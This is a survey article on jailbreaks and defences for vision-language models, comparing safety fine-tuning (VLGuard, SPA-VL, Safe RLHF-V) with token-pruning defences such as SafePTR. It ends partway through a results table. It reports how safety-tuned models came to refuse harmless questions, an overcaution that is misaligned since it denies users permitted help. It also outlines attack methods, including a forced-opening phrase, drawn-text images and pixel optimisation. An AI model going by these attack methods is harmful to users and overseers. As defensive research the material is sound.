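# Safety fine-tuning and token-level defences for vision-language models: what each costs in training, speed and usefulness

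## How vision-language models are attacked, defended and scored

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Developers usually build one by attaching an image-processing component to a chat model already trained to decline harmful requests. The resulting VLM often refuses such requests less reliably than the original chat model. It may answer a request that comes with an image even though it would decline the same request as plain text. An input designed to get such an answer is called a jailbreak.

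Two competing approaches aim to make vision-language models safer. Safety fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples in which harmful requests are refused and harmless ones are answered. Token-level defences leave the model's weights unchanged and remove or weaken parts of the input while the model runs. Both have drawbacks, and comparing them requires some knowledge of how these models process images and how researchers score the results.

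### From picture to tokens

Much of the defence research uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). It has three parts. A vision encoder called CLIP processes the picture at 336 × 336 pixels. A small projection network converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size that the language model uses. Vicuna, a chat model with 7 or 13 billion parameters, generates the answer from those vectors and the user's text.

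The encoder divides the picture into a grid of 24 × 24 patches and produces one vector for each, which makes 576 vectors per image. In the original LLaVA the projection was a single matrix, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) writes as

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

where Z_v holds the encoder's patch vectors, W is a matrix learned in training, and the vectors in H_v have the same length as the vectors that stand for words. LLaVA-1.5 puts a two-layer network in place of W. Each resulting vector is a visual token, and from here on the language model processes it in the same way as a word, although no word in the vocabulary need correspond to it.

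The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 7B model. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, a vector of a few thousand numbers, which the layer updates by attention, mixing in information only from the tokens before it. The last input token is therefore the only one whose hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. The model produces the first word of its answer from that state, which is why so many safety studies examine it. The model also stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. A defence can delete or shrink the image's entries in this store, which is called the key-value cache.

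Attention compares tokens in pairs, so its computation grows with the square of the input's length. This matters more for newer models, which can use far more visual tokens than LLaVA-1.5's 576 per image. *ResPrune* (2026) gives figures of up to 2,880 for LLaVA-NeXT and over 10,000 for Qwen2.5-VL at high resolution. LLaVA-NeXT's maximum is five times LLaVA-1.5's count, which means about 25 times as many pairs of visual tokens. Token pruning reduces this computation by dropping some visual tokens before or partway through the language model. Many of them are redundant. In *Don't Ask the LLM*, Shin, Lim and colleagues (2026) kept 64 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 and retained about 96% of its benchmark performance. Token-level safety methods rely on the same redundancy.

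### Why an image weakens refusal

Some of the damage to a vision-language model's safety happens during training. LLaVA's developers taught Vicuna to answer questions about images by updating its weights on 665,000 instruction examples, and this kind of training can overwrite what the model learned earlier about refusing. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, measured the loss by giving the same text-only prompts to Vicuna-7B and to the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. On the 200 unsafe prompts in a test called XSTest, Vicuna complied with 9.5% and LLaVA with 26.5%. LLaVA also answered more of the harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, 91.2% against Vicuna's 74.0%. Visual training therefore made the model more likely to answer requests in general, including harmful ones.

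Harmful training data is an obvious possible cause of the safety loss. Researchers used a classifier to flag 247 items in LLaVA's training set as harmful, then retrained the model without them. Compliance with unsafe prompts fell only to 22.5%. In the 13B model, however, the same cleaning reduced compliance from 10.0% to 6.5%, close to the 5.5% of Vicuna, its underlying language model, so how much the data explains seems to depend on the model. There is also some dispute about the size of the loss. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found very little safety damage in the fine-tuned language model itself.

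Training cannot fully explain why a vision-language model gives unsafe answers, because the same weights behave differently with and without an image. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues paired each of 1,110 harmful text requests with a harmless photograph that the request did not need. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of the requests with the photographs and 1.9% without them. Replacing the photographs with a blank image gave 56.9%, so their content made little difference. The hidden states of the last token fell into two separate regions, one for text-only inputs and one for inputs with any image. The researchers' explanation is that Vicuna, LLaVA's language model, learned to refuse harmful requests in the text-only region and that this does not carry over to the other.

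In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gap between the two clusters causes the drop in refusals or only correlates with it. They collected prompts that LLaVA-1.5-7B always refused as text. With images attached, the model refused 16% of a held-out set of 63. When they subtracted the average image-induced shift from the hidden state at one middle layer, refusals rose to 62%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left refusals at 16%. The shift therefore causes much of the failure in this model, though evidently not all of it.

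The effect of the shift on the model is less settled. Zou and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell safe from unsafe requests using the model's hidden states. These were about 90% accurate on text and about 65% accurate when images were included, and a classifier trained on text labelled roughly 70% of the unsafe image requests as safe. On this account, the image keeps the model from detecting the harm. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, object that such experiments move the harmful part of the request into the image and replace it in the text with something like "this activity", so the rewording may explain the result. They kept the text plainly harmful and found that harmless requests, refused requests and successful jailbreaks formed three separable groups. Many of the jailbroken answers also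 contained warnings that what they went on to describe was dangerous or illegal. They hypothesise that the model detects the harm but fails to refuse. Each account may hold for its own kind of input, although the warnings also appeared when the harm was only in the image, which favours the second. A defence based on the first account tries to help the model detect the harm, while one based on the second has to trigger the refusal.

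Adding an image can make a model refuse more or less readily, depending on the model. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank white canvas to harmful and harmless requests in 22 model settings (17 open models, some with a reasoning mode switched on and off). Seven settings refused less readily with the canvas, ten refused more readily, and five showed no clear change. A LLaVA-1.5 retrained on the cleaned data refused 61.8% of harmful requests sent as text alone and 29.3% with the canvas. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the canvas raised refusals of harmless requests from 40.0% to 74.1%.

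Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, from ten recent models, that refusal depends mainly on the text. Five of the ten refused more than 90% of direct harmful requests whether the image was absent, blank, safe, harmful or a rendering of the request as text. Zhang and colleagues call the conclusion incorrect, but the two teams' measurements conflict less than their claims. Both found that Qwen3-VL-8B refuses about 97% of harmful requests as text and 98.5% with a blank image, which suggests that the image has almost no effect. But on harmless requests that sound risky, the same blank image raised refusals from 50.3% to 77.6%. A well-trained model already refuses nearly all blatantly harmful requests, so a test made only of them misses this change. The large safety failures of LLaVA-1.5 are real, but they are a poor guide to how a 2026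 model will behave.

### Kinds of attack

Attackers can use images in four broad ways. They can write the harmful words in the picture, so the accompanying text looks innocent. They can supply a picture related to the request, with text that refers to whatever the picture shows. They can perturb an image by optimising its pixels until the model complies, often with changes a person would not notice. Or they can take a jailbreak written for text-only models and send it with any image, even noise.

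Images of written text seem to elicit harmful answers more often than related pictures do, at least from LLaVA-1.5-7B. In *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the model gave harmful answers to 41% of requests in plain text and 45% when a generated picture of the key phrase conveyed the harmful part. The rate rose to 72% when the image showed the phrase in writing, and combining the picture with the written phrase added less than one percentage point.

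### Families of defence

Defences differ mainly in where they intervene:

- Safety fine-tuning changes the weights by further training on refused and answered examples; VLGuard, the dataset of Zong and colleagues, is the usual reference point.
- A token-level defence removes, weakens or replaces input tokens inside the model, as in the dynamic token reweighting of Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Dynamic Token Reweighting*.
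- A safety prompt adds written instructions to inspect the image and decline harmful requests.
- Image-to-text conversion replaces the picture with a caption, so that the language model faces the kind of input on which it learned to refuse.
- Changes to hidden states or output probabilities let all the tokens through and correct the model's internal vectors, or its odds for the next word, as it runs.

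The second and last families overlap. Some token-level methods use the refusal direction, the direction in hidden-state space that separates refused from answered requests, to choose which tokens to weaken. Hidden-state methods subtract a similar direction.

### Keeping score

Attack success rate (ASR) measures safety, and lower is safer:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{harmful requests that get a harmful answer}}{\text{all harmful requests tested}}$$

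Over-refusal measures the opposite error:

$$\text{Over-refusal} = \frac{\text{harmless requests refused}}{\text{all harmless requests tested}}$$

Utility is performance on ordinary tasks. To compare a defended model with the original over K benchmarks, one can average the share of each score that survives:

$$\text{Utility retained} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{score on benchmark } k \text{ with the defence}}{\text{score on benchmark } k \text{ without it}}$$

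Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to two models. Model A refuses all 200. Model B answers 10 of the harmful requests and refuses 5 of the harmless ones. Model A has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, a perfect safety score, while Model B has 10%. But Model A's over-refusal rate is 100%, compared with 5% for Model B. ASR alone therefore favours Model A, even though it is no more useful than a program that refuses every input.

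Real models come uncomfortably close. In the text-only runs of Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B refused 99.2% of harmful requests, and also 87.4% of harmless ones that sound risky. Gemma-3-12B refused 76.9% and 4.5%. To separate good discrimination from mere strictness, the team borrowed a measure from signal detection theory. With H the share of harmful requests refused, F the share of harmless requests refused, and z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

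$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

d′ measures how well a model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and c is the threshold for refusing, with a lower c meaning more refusals. A model that refuses both kinds of request equally often has a d′ of zero, even if its ASR is low. Gemma-3-12B has a d′ of 2.42 and Qwen3.5-9B 1.25, although Qwen3.5-9B ranks higher on harmful requests alone. A defence that only lowers c makes the model refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

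ASR also depends on how harmful answers are identified. Zong and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a fixed list of refusal phrases. Jiang and colleagues ask another language model to judge whether the answer is harmful. The choice of method can affect the score more than the defence does. When Yin and colleagues scored undefended models on image jailbreaks, refusal rates were 11% to 32% with a phrase list applied to the start of the answer and 81% to 95% with a language-model judge. Switching to the language-model judge mostly preserved the ranking of the defences against a random control, but reduced the average gain from subtracting the image shift from 41 points to 8. ASRs from different papers are comparable only if the papers judged answers the same way.

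Seven benchmarks supply most of the numbers in this field.

| Benchmark | What it contains | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 1,680 harmful or off-limits questions in 13 scenarios, each with three images (5,040 pairs) | ASR under related pictures and drawn text |
| FigStep | Harmful instructions drawn as text in an image | ASR under drawn text |
| JailBreakV-28K | Jailbreak prompts with photographs, stylised pictures, noise or blank images | ASR when text jailbreaks come with an image |
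| XSTest | 200 unsafe and 250 safe text questions, the safe ones worded to sound dangerous | Compliance with the unsafe, over-refusal on the safe |
| MOSSBench | Harmless requests with images that tend to trigger refusal | Over-refusal with images |
| MME | 2,374 short questions, yes/no in the perception part | Utility: perception and reasoning |
| MM-Vet | 218 open questions, graded by GPT-4 | Utility: six visual and language skills in free-form answers |

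Without any defence, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 1,510.7 on the perception part of MME and 31.1 on MM-Vet. Some papers, including *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026), also count refusals on MM-Vet as a measure of over-refusal. This is an easy test because MM-Vet's questions are ordinary, and a model that passes it could still refuse many of the requests in XSTest or MOSSBench.

MM-SafetyBench needs the most careful reading because five of its thirteen scenarios count an answer as unsafe mainly for giving opinions or professional advice. These five cover political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice, and LLaVA-1.5-7B already fails 79% to 95% of their prompts as plain text. Averaged over the other eight scenarios, which include illegal activity, hate speech and fraud, its ASR is about 11% with text alone and about 56% when the image combines a picture with drawn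 text. The image therefore raises ASR on plainly dangerous requests far more than the overall rise from 41% to 72% suggests. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) tests on only eight scenarios, because text-only models do badly on the rest. Its scores are not comparable with those from all thirteen scenarios, even where both are reported as a single MM-SafetyBench figure.

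## The case that safety fine-tuning costs little

Supporters of safety fine-tuning reason that if visual training overwrote the refusals of LLaVA's chat model, a small number of new examples might restore them. Developers would do the extra training only once, and the finished model would run as fast as the original because its size and structure would be the same. It should also keep its other skills, since the safety examples are few compared with the data it has already learned from.

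Zong and colleagues made this case in 2024 with VLGuard, the first public safety training set for vision-language models. Their results still provide the best evidence for it, along with some of the best evidence against it.

### The training objective

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, write safety fine-tuning as the minimisation of a sum of two losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_u(\theta; D_u) + \gamma\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r), \qquad \gamma \ge 0$$

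Here θ stands for the model's weights. D_u contains harmful requests, each with an image and a written refusal. D_r contains ordinary requests with ordinary answers. In supervised fine-tuning both losses have the same form. For a prompt x and a target answer made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is low when the model gives the target answer a high probability.

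The weight γ controls how much the ordinary examples count. With γ at zero, only the refusals matter, and a model can reach a low loss by refusing everything. With a very large γ, the refusals hardly affect the model's parameters. A developer can also set the balance by changing the mix of examples. If N_u refusals and N_r ordinary answers go into one pool and training minimises the average loss over the pool, the effect is roughly the same as setting γ = N_r/N_u.

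### How the VLGuard study worked

The researchers took 2,000 training images from five existing collections, which included Flickr photographs, hateful memes, pictures of weapons and cigarettes, and deceptive advertisements. They used GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model, to label each image as harmful or harmless. For each of the 977 images labelled harmful, GPT-4V wrote one instruction about the image and a refusal that explained the problem. For each of the 1,023 harmless images, it wrote a harmless question with an answer and a harmful question with a refusal. This produced about 3,000 instruction-response pairs, about 2,000 of them refusals.

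The labels are imperfect. A researcher who judged 100 images without seeing GPT-4V's verdicts agreed with 81 of them. The team also says GPT-4V's price limited the training set to 2,000 images, so "almost no cost" covers the training but not creating the data.

One of the two ways to use VLGuard is post-hoc fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on the dataset plus 5,000 examples drawn at random from the model's original training data. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this meant three passes over about 8,000 examples in batches of 128, or fewer than 200 updates to the weights. It took under an hour on two A100 GPUs. Training was faster still with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

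Mixed fine-tuning adds VLGuard to the full set of visual training data and reruns that whole stage of training. The safety data makes up only 0.3% of LLaVA's training mix. This adds almost no work for a developer who is about to train a new model anyway, but for the owner of a finished model it is much more work than the post-hoc method.

Both methods nearly eliminated harmful answers on the image tests. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) for LLaVA-1.5-7B, scored with the list of refusal phrases. AdvBench is a set of about 500 harmful instructions in plain text. In its harder version, each instruction ends with an order to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's".

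| Test | Original | Post-hoc | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep (drawn text) | 90.4% | 0% | 0% |
| VLGuard, harmful images | 72.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| VLGuard, harmful requests about harmless images | 87.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| AdvBench, plain | 6.5% | 0% | 0.2% |
| AdvBench, forced opening | 78.3% | 13.1% | 10.6% |

The FigStep result does not depend on the phrase list. When Llama Guard, a model trained to classify harmful text, classified the responses instead, the ASR was 88.8% for the original model and 0% for both fine-tuned versions. The researchers got similar results with the 13B LLaVA and with MiniGPT-v2, which has a different design. Post-hoc training reduced MiniGPT-v2's FigStep ASR from 93.6% to 2.0%.

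A few hundred safety images were enough to make the model refuse most plainly worded harmful requests, although resistance to the forced opening kept improving as the team added more. The team also trained the model on 500 images with every privacy example removed. It still refused all the privacy-related harmful images in the test set, so it had learned something broader than a list of forbidden topics. This was a fairly gentle test of generalisation, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images.

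### Evidence that the model stays useful

Safety training did little or no harm to performance on ordinary benchmarks, measured as the average score on two language tests and two visual question-answering tests. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 55.2 before safety training, 56.3 after post-hoc training with LoRA and 56.5 after mixed training. Among the models trained post-hoc, the 13B LLaVA lost the most, falling from 59.3 to 59.1.

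Chen and colleagues, who criticise the method, found much the same when they tested VLGuard-trained models. On VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 78.5% to 78.2% with mixed training and 78.0% with post-hoc training. Across VQAv2, TextVQA and ScienceQA, both versions kept about 99% of the original's scores. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, both versions improved by about two or three points. This may not mean that they understand images better, because many VizWiz questions can't be answered from the picture, and a model that declines more readily could score higher on those.

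Zong and colleagues also had three raters compare answers from the original and fine-tuned models, without knowing which was which, on 30 items from each part of the VLGuard test set. For harmless requests, the raters showed no consistent preference, choosing the fine-tuned model between 42% and 55% of the time, depending on the model. For harmful requests, they chose it 77% to 100% of the time. With only 30 harmless requests, chance alone can easily move a win rate by nine points in either direction, so the raters could have noticed a collapse in quality, but a modest decline would have been hard to detect.

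### What happened to harmless requests

The most important result against the claim came from training on VLGuard alone, without the 5,000 ordinary examples. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 91.2% of the safe questions in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process, before this training and 41.6% after it. Its average on the visual benchmarks barely changed, going from 61.4 to 61.6. A model can therefore start refusing most of the harmless questions in XSTest without its benchmark scores falling, so the good scores in the previous section are not enough to show that fine-tuning keeps a model useful.

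VLGuard contains about 1,000 harmless questions with answers, but these did not stop the model from refusing more safe questions. They are mostly simple questions about pictures, unlike XSTest's alarmingly worded ones. Adding 5,000 of LLaVA's own training examples brought the share of safe questions answered back up to 80.8%. Adding 5,000 text-only examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, brought it to 81.1%. Either kind of ordinary data reversed most of the drop, but the model still refused about one safe question in five, compared with one in eleven for the original model.

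Whether 80.8% counts as a loss depends on the baseline. Vicuna-7B, before any visual training, answered only 74.0%. The measures d′ (discrimination) and c (the refusal threshold, where lower is stricter) make the comparison clearer. Calculated from the study's XSTest figures, they are:

| Model | Safe questions answered | Unsafe questions answered | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 74.0% | 9.5% | 1.95 | −0.33 |
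| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 91.2% | 26.5% | 1.98 | 0.36 |
| With VLGuard alone | 41.6% | 0% | – | – |
| Post-hoc | 80.8% | 6.0% | 2.43 | −0.34 |
| Mixed | 82.4% | 4.0% | 2.68 | −0.41 |

Visual training left d′ almost unchanged and loosened the threshold. Post-hoc fine-tuning returned the threshold to almost exactly where Vicuna had it, and the model now separated the two kinds of question better than Vicuna did. This is about the best reading of the evidence that the supporters could hope for: the ten points lost since LLaVA were mostly a looseness that the visual training had introduced. (The formula gives an infinite d′ for a model that refuses every unsafe question. Counting 199.5 refusals out of 200, a common workaround, gives VLGuard alone a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of about −1.5, which is an extremely strict threshold.)

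The mix of examples helps explain the pattern. By the rough formula above, training on VLGuard alone corresponds to a γ of about 0.5, post-hoc training to about 3 and mixed training to more than 300. The results collapsed at the lowest value but hardly differed between the other two, even though their γ values differed a hundredfold. The training schedules also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of γ. Still, it suggests that a developer has to include enough ordinary data but need not tune the amount very finely.

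Part of the improvement over Vicuna may come from how refusals were counted. VLGuard trains a model to refuse in the same stock phrases that the phrase list detects, while Vicuna may decline in words that the list misses. When Llama Guard classified the answers to XSTest's unsafe questions, the rate of harmful answers was 1.5% for Vicuna, 11.0% for LLaVA, 4.0% for the post-hoc model and 8.0% for the mixed model. By this measure, fine-tuning recovered some of the lost safety but didn't reach Vicuna's level. Llama Guard also makes errors (it missed a fake product review that the researchers considered harmful), so the truth may lie between the two sets of figures.

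XSTest also contains no images, and the study had no comparable test of harmless requests paired with alarming pictures. Chen and colleagues later found that changing a single word could make VLGuard-trained models refuse most harmless questions about images.

### Where the small dataset fell short

Text-only safety data would take even less work to obtain, since researchers had already made such datasets for language models. Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA on one of these, along with the same 5,000 ordinary examples. This worked on text, and did slightly better than VLGuard on AdvBench with the forced opening (an ASR of 8.9% against 13.1%). It barely helped on FigStep, where ASR fell from 90.4% to 87.0%.

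It also barely helped when the harmful request was in plain text beside a harmless image, where ASR went from 87.5% to 85.1%. The model did not need the image to recognise those requests, so the result fits the explanation that refusals learned from text do not carry over to inputs with images. Different subject matter may also have contributed, because VLGuard counts requests for medical advice and political opinions as harmful. In either case, a developer needs safety examples with images, which are more expensive to produce.

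More determined attackers could still get through. The team tried Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request until the target complies. It succeeded on 62% of requests against the original LLaVA-1.5-7B, 34% against the post-hoc version and 20% against the mixed one. They also tested an attack that uses access to the weights to optimise an image's pixels, and measured how often the answers were toxic. Without the attack, the rate was 39.0% for the original and 15.2% for the post-hoc model. Under attack, the post-hoc model's rate rose to 37.9%, almost the same as the original's without an attack. The researchers present VLGuard as an initial layer of safety, which fits these figures.

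### Larger datasets built on preferences

Later projects also retrained models on safety data, but they used preference datasets. VLGuard has one correct response for each request, usually a refusal if the request is harmful. A preference dataset gives two responses and marks the better one, so it can also teach a model to prefer a helpful safe answer to a curt refusal.

In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 100,788 such comparisons, 93,258 of them for training. They collected about 32,000 training images from the web and used Google's Gemini models to write up to three prompts for each. Twelve models generated the responses. GPT-4V then picked the better of two responses, putting harmlessness first and helpfulness second. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the team kept only the pairs with consistent verdicts. Because no human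 had to label the pairs, the dataset could grow to about thirty times the size of VLGuard.

The team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on these pairs by two methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on the comparisons directly. For a prompt x with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

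where π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the original, σ is the logistic function and β sets how closely the model must stay to the original. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes an extra step. It first trains a reward model to predict which response wins, then has the vision-language model write its own answers and adjusts the weights towards those with high rewards.

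Average ASR on MM-SafetyBench fell from 20.5% to 0.6% with DPO on 30,000 comparisons, and to 0.45% with PPO on 90,000. With 1,000 comparisons, it was still 18.8% under either method, and DPO needed 5,000 to bring it below 5%. Differences in training may help explain why VLGuard succeeded with only 2,000 images. Zhang and colleagues made one pass over the data with a learning rate a tenth of VLGuard's or less, and they say they did not choose their settings for the best performance.

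They report that general ability "does not significantly decline". That is fair on average across their eight benchmarks, where the DPO model trained on 30,000 comparisons retained about 97% of the original's scores and the PPO model trained on 90,000 retained about 99%. But the DPO model lost more on some benchmarks. Its score fell from 85.9 to 78.6 on POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see absent objects, and from 62.0 to 58.0 on GQA, which tests reasoning about scenes. A three-point rise on VizWiz partly offset these losses.

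GPT-4 rated the models' answers as more helpful when they were trained on more data. But the team did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests, and one of its examples of improvement is debatable. When asked which illegal drugs do the most lasting damage, the original LLaVA named heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine and described their dangers, which could have helped someone who wanted to warn a teenager about drugs. The DPO model declined to discuss illegal substances or their consequences.

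Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, tried to avoid this kind of exchange by scoring safety and helpfulness separately. Their dataset, BeaverTails-V, has about 32,000 prompts. Each pair of responses carries one preference for helpfulness and another for safety, along with a label for how severe any harm is. From these they trained a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. The vision-language model then learns to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost of its answers at or below zero. In practice the training solves

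$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

where J_R and J_C are the average reward and cost of the model's answers.

The multiplier λ works like γ, except that it weights safety instead of ordinary usefulness and changes during training. It rises while the answers are too harmful and falls once they are safe enough. The researchers capped it because training could collapse without a limit. When they fixed λ instead, the results for Qwen2-VL-7B depended heavily on the value they chose, and at the extremes the model wrote gibberish. With the adaptive version, win rates for helpfulness and safety both stayed at about 70% whatever the starting value. The method also includes a loss on ordinary instruction data to protect existing skills, as VLGuard's post-hoc recipe does.

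Ji and colleagues report that their training method, Safe RLHF-V, improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%, with no loss. They also used GPT-4o to compare the answers of differently trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with the original model's on BeaverTails-V. GPT-4o judged the answers of a version trained only for safety to be safer 95.7% of the time, compared with 57.9% for Safe RLHF-V and 23.5% for a version trained with DPO only for helpfulness. Safe RLHF-V also won 77.0% of the helpfulness comparisons. It therefore improved on the original in both respects, but gave up most of the safety gain achieved by training only for safety.

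The helpfulness figure also covers only prompts from safety datasets, and the team told GPT-4o to ignore harm when judging helpfulness and to give bare refusals no credit. The gain shows that the model wrote fuller answers to mostly risky requests. It is weak evidence about skills such as reading charts or counting objects. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later found in *ContraSafe-VL* that these skills had slipped somewhat in newer models trained on either preference dataset.

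## The case for acting on tokens while the model runs

Even a small round of safety fine-tuning needs suitable images, written refusals and access to the model's weights, and a developer has to repeat it for each new model. Supporters of token-level defences think most of this work is unnecessary. They argue that the language model can still refuse harmful requests, but something in the input prevents it. A defence that weakens or removes that part of the input should restore the refusals without training. The rest of the image would reach the model as usual, so answers to harmless questions should not get worse.

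Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) make the boldest version of this argument in *SafePTR*. They report that "less than 1%" of tokens, in a few fairly early layers, are responsible for unsafe behaviour. They criticise fine-tuning as expensive, poor at handling unfamiliar attacks, and unable to identify the tokens that cause a jailbreak. Their example of the expense is TGA, which used 1.2 million training samples and 64 V100 GPUs. VLGuard's post-hoc training took under an hour, so the criticism about expense fits some kinds of fine-tuning much better than others.

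They also criticise the other defences that need no training. Turning the image into a caption does nothing about a jailbreak written in the text. A fixed safety prompt can make a model overcautious, as in their example of a model that treats a toy water gun as a real weapon.

*Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, the CVPR 2026 version of a paper by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), has the same aim but does not make the claim about a tiny group of tokens. Its method, DTR, gives every visual token its own weight and adjusts the weights for each request.

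### How SafePTR chooses its layers

SafePTR is short for Safe Prune-then-Restore. Its developers first looked for the layers where harmful content has the most influence. Using image attacks from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, they moved a window of two or four consecutive layers through the model. At each position, they removed the hidden states of whichever part of the input carried the attack and measured the ASR.

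The most vulnerable layers were 7 and 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, and 4 and 5 in DeepSeek-VL2. The team reports that removing the harmful input from two to four of these layers reduced the attack success rate from 67.3% to 4.2%. Removing it from later layers helped much less.

This is good evidence that harmful content has to pass through certain layers to affect the answer. It is little evidence of how many tokens carry that content, because the test removed the entire influence of the image or the text. Some of the fall in ASR may also have occurred because the model couldn't read instructions drawn in a picture and so couldn't follow them, whether or not it would have refused.

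### How it chooses its tokens

To decide which tokens to drop, SafePTR compares each one with a safety instruction. The instruction asks the model to answer safely and accurately, and to reply "I am sorry" if the content is harmful. For a token with hidden state v and an instruction with hidden state s at the same layer, the distance is

$$1 - \frac{v \cdot s}{\|v\|\,\|s\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the distance is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

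SafePTR uses this measure because inputs that led to harmful answers tended to lie further from safety instructions than inputs that did not. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average positions of the two groups were 0.11 apart on MM-SafetyBench and 0.14 apart on FigStep. In MiniGPT-4, the gaps were 0.13 and 0.02. SafePTR still reduced MiniGPT-4's ASR on FigStep from 53.4% to 3.6% despite the tiny gap there, so distance from the instruction can't fully explain why the method works.

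The "less than 1%" figure comes from counting the tokens whose distance exceeded a threshold. These made up 0.62% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's tokens on MM-SafetyBench and 0.56% on FigStep. MiniGPT-4's share was also below 1% on both, but DeepSeek-VL2's was 1.66% and 1.25%, so the claim fails for one of the three models. In one violent scene, the distant tokens covered armed figures, smoke and terrain, but several patches of plain background were just as distant. The researchers suggest that some of these tokens may be "attention sinks", which receive a lot of attention and dominate the model's hidden states.

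The percentage depends on the threshold, and a token can be far from a safety instruction without causing harm. The defence also drops 10% of tokens by default, far more than 1%. When the team tried dropping 2.5%, about four times the share it had labelled harmful in LLaVA, ASR on MM-SafetyBench was still 43.6%. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a handful of tokens cause the harm, at least if distance from a safety instruction is the way to find them.

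### SafePTR on a single image

Suppose a user sends LLaVA-1.5-7B one image, which becomes 576 visual tokens, and a text prompt of 40 tokens.

1. The layers before layer 7 process the whole input as usual, together with the safety instruction.
2. At layer 7, SafePTR measures the distance from the instruction to each of the 576 visual tokens. It drops the most distant 10%, or about 58, and leaves 518.
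3. It ranks the 40 text tokens separately and drops 4 of them. Image and text vectors lie at different typical distances from the instruction, so a single ranking could take nearly all its deletions from one type.
4. Layers 7 and 8 process the remaining 518 visual and 36 text tokens, which can no longer take in anything from the dropped ones. A parallel copy of the full input goes through the same two layers without any deletions.
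5. Before layer 9, SafePTR fills the gaps with the dropped tokens' hidden states from the parallel copy. The surviving tokens keep the states they acquired without them. The model then continues with all 576 visual tokens and all 40 text tokens.

(The paper's equation for the last step takes the dropped tokens from the pruned path, where they no longer exist. The surrounding text describes restoring tokens that the method had pruned, which only works the other way round.)

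Chen and colleagues call this last step the restoration of benign features, but it restores all 58 dropped visual tokens, including any that showed a weapon. The protection therefore depends on timing. If harmful content has its effect in layers 7 and 8, the dropped tokens return too late to cause harm. The team argues that later layers mainly combine image and text and refine the wording, so the returning tokens can help with the answer without making the attack effective again.

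SafePTR is also partly a safety prompt, because the instruction's hidden states stay in the sequence alongside the user's request. The instruction might therefore provide most of the protection, with the deletions adding little. The result with 2.5% of tokens removed is evidence against this, because most of the attacks that had worked on the undefended model still worked, even though the instruction was presumably present.

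### SafePTR's results

The researchers tested three models, using GPT-4 to judge answers on MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, and Llama Guard 3 to judge those on JailBreakV-28K. Each cell gives the score without the defence and then with it.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4-7B | DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, ASR | 52.3% → 1.3% | 44.7% → 8.0% | 59.4% → 3.5% |
| FigStep, ASR | 51.0% → 1.6% | 53.4% → 3.6% | 54.4% → 0.4% |
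| JailBreakV-28K, ASR | 51.7% → 1.0% | 58.3% → 6.5% | 72.7% → 2.5% |
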